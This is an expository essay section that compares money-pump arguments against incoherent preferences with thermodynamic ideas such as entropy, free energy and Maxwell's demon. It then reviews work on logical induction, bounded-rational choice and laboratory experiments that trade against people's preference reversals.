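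Dividing an agent's payments by something like a temperature can make her ranking consistent, but it doesn't stop her from losing money. Suppose she pays $5 to go from A to B and $4 to go from B to C, then accepts $6 to return to A. She loses $3 per lap. If we divide the last amount by 2/3, the total becomes 5 + 4 − 9 = 0, which gives numbers that rank C above B above A. The dealer still collects $3 per lap because the trades are in dollars. If an agent pays to make all three swaps, rescaling can't even produce a ranking, because three positive amounts can't add up to zero, whatever positive numbers we divide them by.

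### Entropy from an ordering

In the late 1990s the physicists Elliott Lieb and Jakob Yngvason derived entropy from an ordering of states, much as von Neumann and Morgenstern derived utility from an ordering of prospects. *Thermal Macroeconomics* (Chater and MacKay, 2025) restates Lieb and Yngvason's axioms and applies them to economies.

The basic relation is accessibility. State Y is accessible from state X if some process can turn X into Y with no other lasting effect than raising or lowering a weight. Two equal bodies at 400 K and 300 K can both end at 350 K, but no process of this kind can return them to their original temperatures. Lieb and Yngvason proved that, given their axioms, there is a function S such that one combination of systems is accessible from another if and only if its total S is at least as high.

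The construction of the entropy S starts with two reference states, X₀ and X₁, where X₁ is accessible from X₀ but not the reverse. The entropy of any state X between them is the fraction λ for which X can change reversibly into a combination of λ parts of X₁ and 1 − λ parts of X₀. The proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem constructs utility in the same way, with probabilities in place of fractions.

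| Entropy | Utility |
|---|---|
| Y is accessible from X | The agent weakly prefers Y to X |
| A fraction λ of one state beside 1 − λ of another | A lottery with probabilities λ and 1 − λ |
| Comparison hypothesis | Completeness |
| One process can follow another | Transitivity |
| Processes can run side by side on separate systems | Independence |
| Vanishingly small additions make no difference | Continuity |
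| S is unique up to a·S + b | u is unique up to a·u + b |

The comparison hypothesis requires that, of any two states containing the same amounts of the same materials, at least one is accessible from the other. Without it, some pairs of states would resemble options with a preferential gap between them, and no single function could describe the ordering. Von Neumann and Morgenstern assume Completeness, while Chater and MacKay derive the comparison hypothesis from other axioms. They call it a very strong claim when applied to an economy.

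The two theories differ more on transitivity. Accessibility is automatically transitive, because a process from X to Y followed by one from Y to Z is a process from X to Z. Nothing comparable guarantees that an agent who prefers Y to X and Z to Y also prefers Z to X. We could define accessibility for the scholar with cyclic preferences by what she can reach through trades she accepts one at a time. That relation would be transitive, but she could get from any of her contracts to any other for a fee, and repeated trades could take her from wealth to poverty.

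### Thermal macroeconomics

Chater and MacKay consider economies in which people exchange goods and money but produce and consume nothing. An outside trader can buy and sell without limit. One state of a group of economies is accessible from another if the trader can bring about the change and end up with the same goods as before, though perhaps more or less money. They assume that every economy settles into a statistical equilibrium, in which people keep trading but the overall pattern stays steady. They also assume that economies can be scaled up or down and divided without changing their other properties.

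From these and some more technical assumptions they derive an economic entropy S, whose total cannot fall when economies come into contact. Money plays the role of energy. They define an economy's temperature T by 1/T = ∂S/∂M, where M is the economy's money and its other goods stay fixed. If only money can move between two economies, it flows from the hotter to the cooler, where an extra unit of money adds more entropy.

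In their simplest model, N similar agents hold G units of one good and M of money, and the entropy is

S = N·log[(G/N)^α·(M/N)^η],

where α and η reflect how much the agents care about goods and money. If N, α and η are all 1, this is the logarithm of apples times coins from the exchange example. The price is then M/G and the temperature is M, so the two exchanges have temperatures of 400 and 300. That is why a trader who had to preserve only their total entropy could take 7.18 coins, the same figure as for two bodies with C = 1.

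Chater and MacKay describe how a trader could profit from a temperature difference without moving goods permanently between economies. She uses a small third economy on a boat:

1. She buys goods from the boat, which leaves it with more money and raises its temperature to that of the hot economy.
2. She lets money flow between the two and sells goods to the boat. As its money passes to her, more flows in from the hot economy.
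3. She cuts the link and keeps selling until the boat is as cool as the cold economy.
4. She links it to the cold economy and buys the goods back, so money flows from the boat into the cold economy.

If every step is reversible, an arbitrageur trading between a hot and a cold economy keeps a fraction 1 − T_cold/T_hot of the money that leaves the hot one. This is the same as the fraction of heat that a Carnot engine converts into work. At temperatures of 400 and 300, it is a quarter.

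*Tests of thermal macroeconomic theory on simulated micro-economies* (Luo, MacKay and Chater, 2024) compared the theory with computer simulations. In one simulation, 100 agents shared 5,000 units of money, half with η = 3 and half with η = 2. The theory gives a temperature of 5,000/250 = 20 and predicts that the two types will hold 60 and 40 units on average over time. The simulated agents' averages approached those values. The agents had utility functions and traded at random, with a bias towards outcomes that both parties liked. Luo and colleagues checked that these economies reach equilibrium but left most of the other axioms for later work. They note that a different kind of trading rule might break one of those axioms by allowing money to circulate among three linked economies.

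Chater and MacKay stress that individuals in their theory need not have complete or transitive preferences. But they assume that an economy as a whole will accept money from the trader and never hand it over for nothing. A money-pump argument is meant to show that a rational agent must behave this way. Thermal macroeconomics shows how much follows if an economy can't be pumped, but gives no reason to think that it can't.

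The scaling assumption is also doubtful. As Chater and MacKay acknowledge, a small country cannot have a miniature aircraft industry. Entropy does not always track welfare either. In one of their examples, people around a small lake keep buying fishing rods until hardly any fish are left. The economy still obeys the second law, but the people who like fishing are worse off.

### The speculator's profit

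An earlier attempt by the physicist Eric Smith and the economist Duncan Foley starts from individual traders. *Classical thermodynamics and economic general equilibrium theory* (2008) points out two faults in the usual analogy between utility and entropy. First, entropy is measurable, while utility in standard trade theory only ranks bundles of goods. Second, voluntary trade raises each person's utility, while in physics only the total entropy has to rise.

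They avoid these problems by considering quasilinear economies, where the value people place on other goods does not depend on how much money they have. Suppose Ann has an apple she values at 1 coin and Ben would pay 4 coins for it. A speculator could buy it for 1, sell it for 4 and keep 3 coins. If Ann and Ben trade directly instead, they share a gain of 3 coins at any price from 1 to 4. The total gain depends only on who had the apple at the start and who has it at the end.

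Smith and Foley prove the general version. In a quasilinear economy, the summed value of people's goods other than the numeraire is a state function. The most a speculator can extract equals the rise in this function, and direct trade raises it by the same amount. If a large outside market also fixes one of the prices, the speculator's profit equals the fall in a counterpart of free energy.

The comparison is exact here because Ann and Ben each have a consistent utility function. The profit comes from a difference between the two of them, and the theory rules out such a difference within either one. Adding up an agent's swap prices relies on the same assumption about money.

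### Trading cycles in noisy markets

Real prices fluctuate, so a trader who buys and then sells the same number of shares may gain by luck. *A Stochastic Thermodynamics Approach to Price Impact and Round-Trip Arbitrage* (Jha, 2025) treats such a round trip as a thermodynamic cycle, in which the cost of trading corresponds to wasted work and market noise to heat. Jha's "Financial Second Law" states that round trips never make money on average.

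The proof depends on three assumptions about prices:

- Apart from the trader's own influence, prices move at random with no upward or downward trend.
- Her trades have a lasting effect on the price that is proportional to how fast she trades. This effect cancels out by the time she has sold everything she bought.
- She also pays a temporary cost that is positive whenever she trades and rises more than proportionally with speed.

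The noise averages to zero and the lasting effect cancels, so only the cost remains. The second assumption matters because a lasting effect of another form can create a money pump. Suppose slow buying pushes a price from $100 up to $110, while selling the same shares quickly pushes it down only to $104. The trader buys at an average of $105 and sells at an average of $107, so she profits if her temporary costs are below $2 a share. The first assumption is also needed, because a trader who could predict a rise would expect to profit. Jha's law therefore describes markets that already offer no predictable gains.

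Jha also shows that the trader's chance of making a profit by luck is at most exp(−W²/2s²), where W is her expected loss and s is the standard deviation of the noise in her profit. With an expected loss of $1 and a standard deviation of $2, the bound is 88 per cent, while the actual chance under Jha's assumptions is about 31 per cent. The proof assumes the noise follows a bell curve, which requires the trader to fix her strategy in advance. A trader who sells as soon as she is ahead can profit more often, although she still loses on average.

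Jha then defines a free energy for a population of traders who are more likely to use cheaper strategies. It equals their average cost minus a "temperature" times the entropy of their choices, and Jha presents it as a limit on average profit. The limit is true but weak, because this free energy is never higher than the cost of the cheapest strategy. It is therefore never tighter than the obvious limit that traders cannot do better on average than the best available strategy.

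A market might offer no profit on small loops of trades and still offer one on a long loop. *Carathéodory, Finite Resources and the Geometry of Arbitrage* (2026) raises this possibility with an example that J. B. Boyling devised for thermodynamics in 1968. The state of a toy market has two coordinates, x and y, and a small move changes the trader's wealth by

y³(1−y)²dx + [y³ − 2(1−y)²]dy.

Near any point we can write this as a temperature-like factor times the change in some state function, just as heat is temperature times the change in entropy. Boyling showed that no single choice of factor and function works across the whole plane. According to the paper, long loops can therefore yield a profit even though small ones can't.

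The formula does not support the claim about small loops. Increasing x from 0 to 1 adds 0.0346 to the trader's wealth when y is 0.6, and reversing that move when y is 0.5 costs 0.0313. The effects of the two changes in y on wealth cancel, so the trader gains 0.0033 by going around this rectangle. Much smaller rectangles also produce a gain. The local condition guarantees a counterpart of entropy, but heat also satisfies that condition and does not sum to zero around a cycle. To rule out arbitrage, the wealth changes themselves must sum to zero around every cycle.

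As a remedy, the paper proposes requiring that a fixed number of summary statistics describe the market, however much data there is. If observations are independent and all come from the same distribution, a known theorem then restricts that distribution to an exponential family. Such families have convenient geometry, but the paper asserts without proof that this geometry makes gains from trading path-independent. The paper acknowledges that assuming independent, identically distributed data excludes crises and sudden changes in market behavior.

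Svozil (2026), in *Against a Universal Trading Strategy*, is more cautious, calling the thermodynamic comparison a formal analogy. He points out that consistent prices, in the sense of the fundamental theorem of asset pricing, already rule out a strategy that always profits, even in a market without trading costs or other friction.

### Markets that do not settle

Thermodynamics describes systems that reach equilibrium. McCauley (2004), in *Thermodynamic Analogies in Economics and Finance*, objects that financial markets never do. The absence of arbitrage opportunities makes prices the same in different places, but it doesn't keep them steady over time. For example, if a share trades in both New York and Tokyo, arbitrage can bring the two prices together, but both will go on rising as long as demand exceeds supply.

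McCauley allows that a market with many buyers and sellers resembles a heat bath in that a small trade barely moves the price, just as taking a little heat from a large bath barely changes its temperature. But the resemblance ends when a crash drives the buyers away. He also criticises an earlier version of Smith and Foley's theory because its "entropy" comes from utility, which nobody can observe, and because the model has no disorder for entropy to measure.

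The criticism about disorder has less force against Chater and MacKay, because entropy does measure disorder in their simple model. For large numbers of agents, it is the logarithm of the volume of possible ways to divide the goods and money, apart from a constant. The objection about equilibrium applies to them directly, because they assume a unique equilibrium and leave production, consumption and outside flows for later work. That objection doesn't affect the two exchanges, whose state is fully known at every moment, or an agent's preferences, which can be cyclic without any equilibrium.

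### Gaps that close and cycles that do not

The trader who moved apples between the two exchanges could not repeat her profit, because each trade narrowed the price gap, and at 3.48 coins no profit was left. The two bodies likewise stop yielding work once their temperatures are equal. The engine gets only about 1 per cent of the 700C of energy that the bodies would release in cooling to absolute zero, and the trader gets only about half a per cent of the 700 coins.

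The agent who loses $3 per lap is as exploitable after one lap as before it, because she has the same goods and will pay the same prices to swap them. If she has $300, takes each offer on its own and keeps to these prices, the dealer can take all her money in a hundred laps. Her prices might change as she became poorer, but the pump itself doesn't correct them.

This is why a perpetual motion machine is the better comparison for cyclic preferences. A machine that did work on every cycle and returned to its original state would violate the conservation of energy. The money pump doesn't violate any such law, because the scholar's state includes her bank balance, which falls by a dollar for every dollar the dealer gains. Chater and MacKay use this distinction when they argue that a trader's greatest possible profit does not depend on the order of her trades. If two reversible routes gave different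 profits, the trader could take one route out and the other back, and gain money even though every economy had recovered all of its own.

If we treat money as energy, we still need to define temperature, and the proposed definitions differ. Chater and MacKay call an economy hot when extra money adds little to its entropy, so which of two economies is hotter can depend on which good serves as money. For example, one island might have few apples and many bananas, and another the opposite. If apples are money, they flow to the first island, so the second is hotter, but if bananas are money, the first is hotter. Jha uses "temperature" in two other senses, one based on the cost and riskiness of a strategy and the other on how strongly traders favour cheap strategies. None of these definitions applies to a single agent with cyclic preferences, and her losses can be calculated without them.

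An analogue of the second law would need a quantity that never falls when an agent trades. For a coherent agent, expected utility is such a quantity, because it does not fall when she accepts an offer she weakly prefers. The scholar prefers C to A, B to C, and A with $20 less to B. A quantity that rose with each of these preferences would be higher for A with $20 less than for A. But she also prefers to keep the $20, so no quantity can rise with all her preferences.

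## What limits on knowledge and computation do to exploitability

Whether anyone can exploit an agent or a market depends on what the exploiter knows and what he can work out in time to use it. The trader who bought apples at one exchange and sold them at another needed to know both prices, and the dean needed to know the scholar's preferences before he could choose his offers. A trader with better information or a faster computer may make a large profit at prices where an ordinary trader can make none.

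### Gains that nobody can take

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, borrowed the term "free energy" from physics for "An Equilibrium of No Free Energy", a chapter of his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*. In a passage quoted in the online post *Activation Energies and Uncertainty*, he imagines "hungry organisms" roaming a market and eating any free energy they find. In a financial market, the free energy consists of predictable price changes. Anyone who foresees a rise can buy beforehand, which raises the price until no predictable rise is left.

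Yudkowsky distinguishes three properties:

- **Efficient.** A market is efficient relative to an observer if she cannot predict how its prices will change. Someone much more intelligent might still predict them. According to one *Book Review*, he considers the short-term relative prices of heavily traded financial assets the most efficient prices in the world.
- **Inexploitable.** A market is inexploitable if nobody can profit from whatever mispricing it contains. Houses in a city may be clearly overpriced, but someone who sees this cannot easily borrow a house, sell it, and buy it back after prices fall.
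- **Adequate.** A society is adequate in some area if it has not left any cheap and well-known way to do a lot of good unused, such as a way to save ten thousand lives for ten dollars each.

Fees can also make a mispricing impossible to exploit. Suppose exactly one of two candidates will win an election. One betting site charges $0.55 for a ticket that pays $1 if the first candidate wins, and another charges $0.40 for a ticket that pays $1 if the second wins. A pair costs $0.95 and pays $1, so the two sites' prices are together incoherent. But if each site keeps 10 per cent of the profit on a winning ticket, the buyer of a pair gains half a cent if the first candidate wins and loses a cent if the second does. No other combination of the two tickets guarantees a gain either.

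An inexploitable system can still have bad results. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, grantmakers fund whatever research brings them prestige. Researchers compete hard for these grants, so none are easy to win. Useful but unglamorous research goes undone, and anyone who switches to it loses her funding. In a later chapter, *Living in an Inadequate World*, he uses the term "Free Energy Fallacy" for the assumption that people can win such a competition just by doing better at what they themselves care about.

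*Activation Energies and Uncertainty* adds another reason why gains can remain unclaimed. Gunpowder releases energy when it burns, but it needs a spark first. Similarly, a new rocket company might be profitable only after a huge investment, and investors may not know how much it will cost or earn. We can always suppose after the fact that an unclaimed gain had a hidden cost, so this explanation is more informative when we can specify the cost separately and work out how much mispricing it should leave.

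### Prices that pay for research

Grossman and Stiglitz (1980) argue in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* that when research is costly, some mispricing must remain to pay for it. If prices already reflected everything that research could uncover, nobody would earn anything by doing research. But if nobody did any, prices could not reflect its results. They call the remaining mispricing an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium".

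In their model, a share's payoff is the sum of two random parts. A trader can pay c to learn the first part in advance, but nobody can learn the second. Informed traders buy more when the first part is high, which pushes up the price. Uninformed traders know how prices and payoffs are usually related, so they can learn something about the first part from the price. They can't work it out exactly, because the supply of shares also varies at random, and a high price may just mean that few shares are available.

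As more traders buy the information, the price reveals more of it and the advantage of being informed shrinks. Traders stop switching when both groups have the same expected utility. If the safe alternative to the share pays no interest, this happens when

(variance of the payoff, given the price) / (variance of the payoff, given the information) = exp(2ac),

where a measures the traders' aversion to risk. Suppose that a is 0.01 per dollar, the information costs $10, and the two parts of the payoff vary equally. Without the price to guide them, uninformed traders would face twice as much variance as informed ones. In equilibrium they face only exp(0.2) ≈ 1.22 times as much, so the price removes about 78 per cent of the uncertainty that research would remove.

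Making the supply of shares more erratic doesn't make the price less informative in equilibrium, because more traders pay for information and their trades exactly offset the extra noise. With no noise, there may be no equilibrium. If anyone paid for information, others could infer all of it from the price, and she would regret paying. But if nobody were informed, someone would want to be, provided the cost was low enough.

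Grossman and Stiglitz proved these results only for one kind of utility function and normally distributed payoffs. They conjectured that the results hold more generally.

Their uninformed traders are expected-utility agents with accurate beliefs about how the market works. Informed traders make better trades on average, but their extra gains only cover what they paid for the information. The remaining mispricing therefore offers no net gain to someone who still has to buy the information, though it would to someone who got it for free.

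### What one bit is worth

The work someone can get from a physical system also depends on what she knows about it. In 1867 James Clerk Maxwell imagined a tiny being, now called Maxwell's demon, who watches the molecules of two gases and opens a small door to let fast ones pass from the colder gas to the hotter. Heat would then flow the wrong way without any work. In 1929 the physicist Leo Szilard reduced the puzzle to a single molecule in a box, surrounded by a heat bath at temperature T:

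1. Slide a partition into the middle of the box.
2. Find out which half contains the molecule. This is one bit of information.
3. Let the molecule push the partition slowly into the empty half and lift a weight as it does so.

Ortega and Braun (2012) show in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* that squeezing one molecule into a fraction p of its space at temperature T takes at least −kT·ln p of work, where k is Boltzmann's constant. For p = 1/2, this minimum is kT·ln 2, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 K, and letting the molecule expand from half the box to the whole box can return the same amount. This doesn't violate the second law, because erasing the record of where the molecule was before the next cycle takes at least as much work.

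In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, found that information has a similar value in gambling. Suppose a bookmaker offers even money on a fair coin, and a gambler learns the result in advance. She can bet everything she has, so that one bit of information doubles her money.

The parallel also holds for unreliable information. Suppose a report on the molecule or the coin is right 90 per cent of the time. The person who receives it should then hedge against error:

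| | Molecule | Coin |
|---|---|---|
| Best response | Move the partition until the side named in the report fills 90% of the box | Bet 80% of her money on the reported result |
| If the report is right | The molecule's space grows 1.8 times, giving 0.59kT of work | Her money grows 1.8 times |
| If it is wrong | The molecule's space shrinks to a fifth, costing 1.61kT | Her money shrinks to a fifth |
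| On average | 0.37kT of work | The logarithm of her money rises by 0.37 |

In both cases 0.37 is ln 2 minus the uncertainty that remains after the report. The gambler's response is best if she wants her money to grow as fast as possible over many bets, which means maximizing its expected logarithm. If she cared only about the expected amount, she would bet everything each time and almost certainly end up with nothing.

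The limit on work is a law of physics, but the limit on winnings depends on the odds. If the bookmaker paid three to one, the same bit would quadruple the gambler's money. If he also heard the tip, he would change the odds and she would gain nothing. His even odds are coherent, so no Dutch book works against him, and he loses only because she knows something he does not.

*Thermodynamics of Gambling Demons* (2020) describes an experiment with a more limited kind of demon. It can only decide when to stop the process, like a gambler deciding when to leave the table, and cannot open a door or otherwise steer the process.

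### Risk and wasted work

Real processes run too fast to be reversible, so they usually take more work than the rise in free energy requires. This excess, the dissipated work, varies from one run to the next and is occasionally negative, although its average is never negative. Ducuara, Skrzypczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Maxwell's Demon walks into Wall Street*, asked how an expected-utility agent would value such a process.

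They introduce the idea with a tax that depends on a coin toss. Heads means paying $1,000, and tails means receiving $100, so the average payment is $450. A fixed tax that the agent considers just as bad as the gamble is called its certainty equivalent. It is above $450 if she dislikes risk and below $450 if she likes it. For an agent whose aversion to risk is a constant r, the certainty equivalent of a random cost w is

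(1/r)·ln E[exp(r·w)],

where E is the average over possible outcomes. With r = 0.001 per dollar, she would accept a fixed tax of up to about $594.

Suppose a process dissipates 1.10kT of work three times out of four and −1.10kT one time in four. To avoid it, a risk-neutral agent would accept a guaranteed loss of up to the average, 0.55kT. An agent with r = 1, measuring work in units of kT, would accept up to 0.85kT. As r increases without limit, this maximum approaches the worst case, 1.10kT. For a risk-seeking agent with r = −1, it is exactly zero.

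Ducuara and colleagues prove that the certainty equivalent always equals a Rényi divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The two distributions here are of the work dissipated when the process runs forwards and when it runs in reverse. The proof relies on Crooks' relation, which gives how much more likely the process is to dissipate a given amount of work than its reverse is to recover it. For r = −1, the certainty equivalent is zero for every process that obeys this relation. The result connects thermodynamics with expected utility, but it assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility and so gives no reason to do so.

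### Prices that no fast trader can beat

A trader may also lack the time to work out what her information implies. The student in the earlier example was 90 per cent confident in a theorem she had not yet proved. A bookie can be certain of taking her money only if he knows the theorem is true. A Dutch book argument against her therefore assumes a bookie who can do mathematics that she cannot.

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, replaced this bookie with traders whose computing time is limited. Their framework has three parts:

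- **Prices.** Each day a reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence in a formal language. She will buy or sell $1 tickets on the sentence at that price.
- **Proofs.** A slow process, such as a program that searches for proofs, adds sentences to a list of established truths.
- **Traders.** A trader has a strategy for each day that specifies how much to buy or sell, given the prices so far. The trader is efficiently computable if the time needed to produce the strategy for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

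A trader exploits the reasoner if the possible values of the trader's holdings never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit. A value is possible if the holdings would have it under some assignment of true and false to the sentences that doesn't contradict the truths established so far. A reasoner satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits her.

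For example, suppose she prices "1 + 1 = 2" at $0.50 forever. A trader that buys one ticket a day risks only what it spends before the proof appears, and then gains $0.50 a day. A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves. Suppose it spends $5 on ten tickets for one sentence at $0.20 each and ten for another at $0.30 each. If a proof appears that at least one of the sentences is true, the tickets are together worth at least $10, even if nobody can tell which sentence is true.

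Trades must vary continuously with prices, without sudden jumps. Otherwise some sentences would have no stable price. One example is the sentence "This sentence's price is below $0.50." If the price is below $0.50, the sentence is true and traders should buy. If it is $0.50 or more, the sentence is false and they should sell. When trades are continuous, buying changes gradually to selling as the price rises, so there is some price at which traders do neither.

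Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can satisfy the criterion. Each day the program combines a growing collection of traders into one, giving each a budget that limits its losses. It then searches for prices at which the combined trader can make at most a tiny gain. If any efficiently computable trader could exploit the prices, the combined trader could too, so limiting the combined trader's gains prevents exploitation by any of them.

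Several results follow from the criterion:

- **Each price settles down.** If a price kept swinging between $0.40 and $0.60, a trader could buy low and sell high forever.
- **The final prices obey the rules of probability.** In particular, they are $1 for every theorem and $0 for every contradiction.
- **Patterns show up before proofs do.** Take any list of theorems that a program can write down quickly. The price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1, even if its proof takes vastly longer than n days to find.
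- **Unpredictable facts get sensible odds.** If no fast method can predict certain distant digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches $0.10.

The last result shows that exploitability depends on the trader's computing power. A trader with enough of it to work out those digits could buy only the winning tickets, at about $0.10 each, and make unlimited money. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) notes that the definition does not require this particular limit on computing time. A reasoner who only has to withstand traders with less computing power needs less computation herself, but her prices will miss more patterns.

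The criterion guarantees very little about any particular day. A reasoner could lose a billion dollars to a trader and still satisfy it, as long as the trader's gains eventually stop growing. Her prices could also be wildly incoherent for a million years before they settle.

No general method can calculate how long a theorem's price will take to approach $1. Suppose a program could take any sentence and any level below $1, and calculate a day after which the price must stay above that level if the sentence is a theorem. We could then test any sentence by searching for a proof while checking whether its price was at or below one of these levels after the calculated day. The search would eventually find a proof of any theorem, and any other sentence would eventually fail a price check because its price stays some distance below $1. We could therefore decide whether any given sentence is a theorem,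 which is impossible for any consistent theory that can describe all computer programs.

The program that Garrabrant and colleagues constructed is too slow to use. It also can't be directed at a question that matters to someone, such as whether Goldbach's conjecture is true, and it doesn't make decisions. The criterion shows that beliefs can improve without instantly obeying every law of logic, but it can't be used to judge whether a particular belief is reasonable now. It allows the student's 90 per cent confidence, but also almost any other confidence she might currently have.

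### A chooser who saves on thinking

Ortega and Braun apply a similar idea to choices. They give the example of an antelope running from a predator, which would be eaten before it had compared every escape route. In their model an agent starts with default probabilities p₀(x) for her options and moves to new probabilities p(x) that maximize

Σ p(x)·U(x) − T·Σ p(x)·ln[p(x)/p₀(x)].

The first sum is her expected utility. The second, called the divergence, measures how far her choices have moved from the default, and T converts this into a loss of utility. The logarithm follows from three assumptions about the effort needed to narrow down possibilities: it depends only on their probabilities, is greater for less likely ones, and adds up over successive steps.

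The best choice probabilities are proportional to p₀(x)·exp(U(x)/T). Suppose two options have utilities of 1 and 0, the default is to choose each with equal probability, and T is 1. The agent then chooses the better option about 73 per cent of the time. Her expected utility is 0.73, or 0.62 after subtracting 0.11 for thinking. As T falls towards zero, the probability that she chooses the best option approaches 1, so expected utility theory is the limiting case. As T grows, her choices move closer to the default.

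An earlier paper, *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011), presents the same trade-off. *A maximum entropy model of bounded rational decision-making with prior beliefs* (2021) interprets the divergence as the resources needed to acquire information.

If the default treats all options equally, the agent's objective is expected utility plus T times the entropy of her choices, apart from a constant. Maximizing it is mathematically the same as minimizing a free energy, with negative utility in place of energy. The resemblance to physical free energy is only formal, because T here is an exchange rate between thinking and utility, not a temperature. Ortega and Braun derive a rate of kT·ln 2 per bit for the molecule in a box, where T is the physical temperature, but they allow a higher rate for a coin, a door or a train.

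An agent of this kind can lose money even though her utility function is complete and transitive. The following calculation is not from Ortega and Braun. Suppose she is indifferent between two goods, and a dealer repeatedly offers to swap the one she has for the other at a fee of f, measured in utility. She considers each offer separately, and her default is to accept half the time. She then accepts with probability

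1/(1 + exp(f/T)).

Her average loss per offer is f times this probability. The dealer gains little from a tiny fee, and she almost always refuses a large one. He does best with a fee of about 1.28T, which she accepts about 22 per cent of the time, for an average loss of about 0.28T per offer. After a hundred offers she has lost about 28T on average and still has one of the two goods she values equally.

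The dealer has to know T to choose the best fee. If he guesses too high and charges 3T, he makes only 0.14T per offer.

By her own standards, she is not making a mistake on any single offer. Refusing for certain would cost her T·ln 2 ≈ 0.69T in thinking, while her actual response costs 0.17T in thinking and 0.28T in fees, a total of 0.45T. But this saving depends on her returning to the same default each time. If she paid 0.69T once and made refusal her new default, she could refuse every later offer at no further cost, and would be better off by the second offer. If she had started with a default of accepting only one such offer in a hundred, the dealer could take at most about 0.004T per offer.

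## Evidence from people, animals and markets

Psychologists can reliably get people to break some of the rules of coherence, so we can check whether they lose money, as the arguments imply they could. Experimenters have tested this most directly with preference reversals, in which a person chooses one bet over another but puts a higher price on the bet she turned down.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

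The psychologists Slovic and Lichtenstein, in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions* (1971), used pairs of bets such as these:

- **P bet.** A 35/36 chance of winning $4 and a 1/36 chance of losing $1.
- **$ bet.** An 11/36 chance of winning $16 and a 25/36 chance of losing $1.50.

The P bet is worth $3.86 on average and the $ bet $3.85. In three experiments, people who chose the P bet often bid more for the $ bet. Slovic and Lichtenstein argue that someone pricing a bet starts with the amount she could win and doesn't reduce it enough to allow for the chance of losing. The $16 prize therefore raises her price for the $ bet but matters less when she compares the two bets directly.

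The economists Grether and Plott designed experiments to discredit this result (*Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, 1979). Their subjects played for real money and still reversed their preferences. Grether and Plott warned that, taken at face value, the data suggest that people are not optimizing anything even in the simplest choices.

*Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?* notes that people choose the $ bet but price the P bet higher far less often than they make the opposite reversal. If people were only making random slips, we might expect the two kinds of reversal to be about equally common. But Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz re-examined the existing data in *Preference Reversals* and found that incentives matter. When people had a financial reason to state their true values, a model with stable preferences and some error fitted the data as well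 as any model could.

Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, in *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (2016), show how a dealer could exploit a preference reversal. Suppose a woman chooses ticket A, the safer one, over ticket B, but values A at $3 and B at $5. The dealer sells her B for $5, swaps it for A, which she prefers, and buys A back for $3. She has lost $2 and has no ticket. Taken at face value, her answers form a cycle, because she prefers A to B, B to $4, and $4 to A.

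The pump doesn't work on everyone whose preferences reverse, because the dealer profits only if the person will pay more for B than she will accept for A. Someone who would not sell B for less than $5 might pay only $2.50 to get it.

### Running the pump in the laboratory

Four experiments measured what happened when somebody traded against people's reversals. The first was by Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985), in *Preference reversal and arbitrage*. Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, and Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003), in *Rationality spillovers*, followed, and Cherry and Shogren ran another in 2007. Arkes and colleagues summarise the results:

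| Experiment | Before arbitrage | After arbitrage |
|---|---|---|
| Berg and colleagues | Few reversals | Just as many reversals, but each cost 39% less on average |
| Chu and Chu, at most two trades | 39 reversals | 5 reversals |
| Chu and Chu, no limit on trades | 55 reversals | 1 reversal after three trades |
| Cherry and colleagues | A reversal rate of 33% | About half that after three rounds, and below 5% after nine |
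| Cherry and Shogren | 54 participants | Only 2 still reversing after three rounds |

Nobody kept losing money indefinitely. Most people stopped reversing their preferences after a few losses. The subjects of the 1985 experiment kept reversing theirs, but the gap between their two prices shrank, which reduced the dealer's profit on each reversal.

Cherry and colleagues tested whether subjects had learned only to be wary of one trading game by also asking for choices and values outside the market. Subjects became more consistent there too, even when the choices were hypothetical or the lotteries concerned the environment. They did so by lowering their stated values, which fits the idea that large prizes had inflated those values. This learning may not extend very far, since Chen, Liu and colleagues found that consistency in the supermarket did not predict consistency in risky choices.

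In *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (2007), Loomes, Starmer and Sugden doubt that these results apply to ordinary markets, where people rarely meet someone who openly trades against their inconsistencies. Repeated auctions are closer to normal experience, and the evidence from them is mixed. Cox and Grether found that reversals fell substantially over five rounds of an auction in which the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. In a later experiment, Loomes and colleagues found no decline over six rounds with real money. Braga, Humphrey and Starmer found that market exposure eliminated the usual reversal but made the opposite one more common, which they attributed to a feature of their procedure. In *The Market* (2004), however, List and Millimet report considerable evidence that market experience makes people more rational.

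### Looking for the costs of incoherence

Arkes and colleagues searched the research literature for evidence that incoherence costs people anything:

- **Intransitive choices.** They found 107 articles about money pumps and Dutch books. None showed a person whom someone had repeatedly exploited through intransitive choices among three or more options.
- **Preference reversals.** Of 1,036 articles, only the four experiments in the table tested for a cost.
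- **Framing.** People often choose differently when someone describes the same options in another way. The only costs they found were indirect, in negotiation exercises where the number of deals could affect business students' grades.
- **Irrelevant options.** Adding a third option sometimes reverses a preference between the first two. None of the 200 publications they found showed that this costs anything.

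Arkes and colleagues also asked about 1,000 researchers on a mailing list for examples. The replies mentioned ten studies, only one of which they thought worth a closer look. In it, people placed hypothetical bets that treated two things happening together as more likely than one of them alone. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had seen the same mistake in 1983 with real payoffs. A person who makes this mistake gives up some chance of winning, even with no dealer involved.

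Arkes and colleagues caution that a lack of evidence for costs is not evidence that there are none. Researchers may have assumed the costs were obvious, or failed to publish studies that found nothing. The laboratory experiments can also support the other side, because when subjects saw what their reversals cost them, they changed their answers, as people do when they discover a mistake. Gustafsson's arguments are unaffected, since they concern only what is rational.

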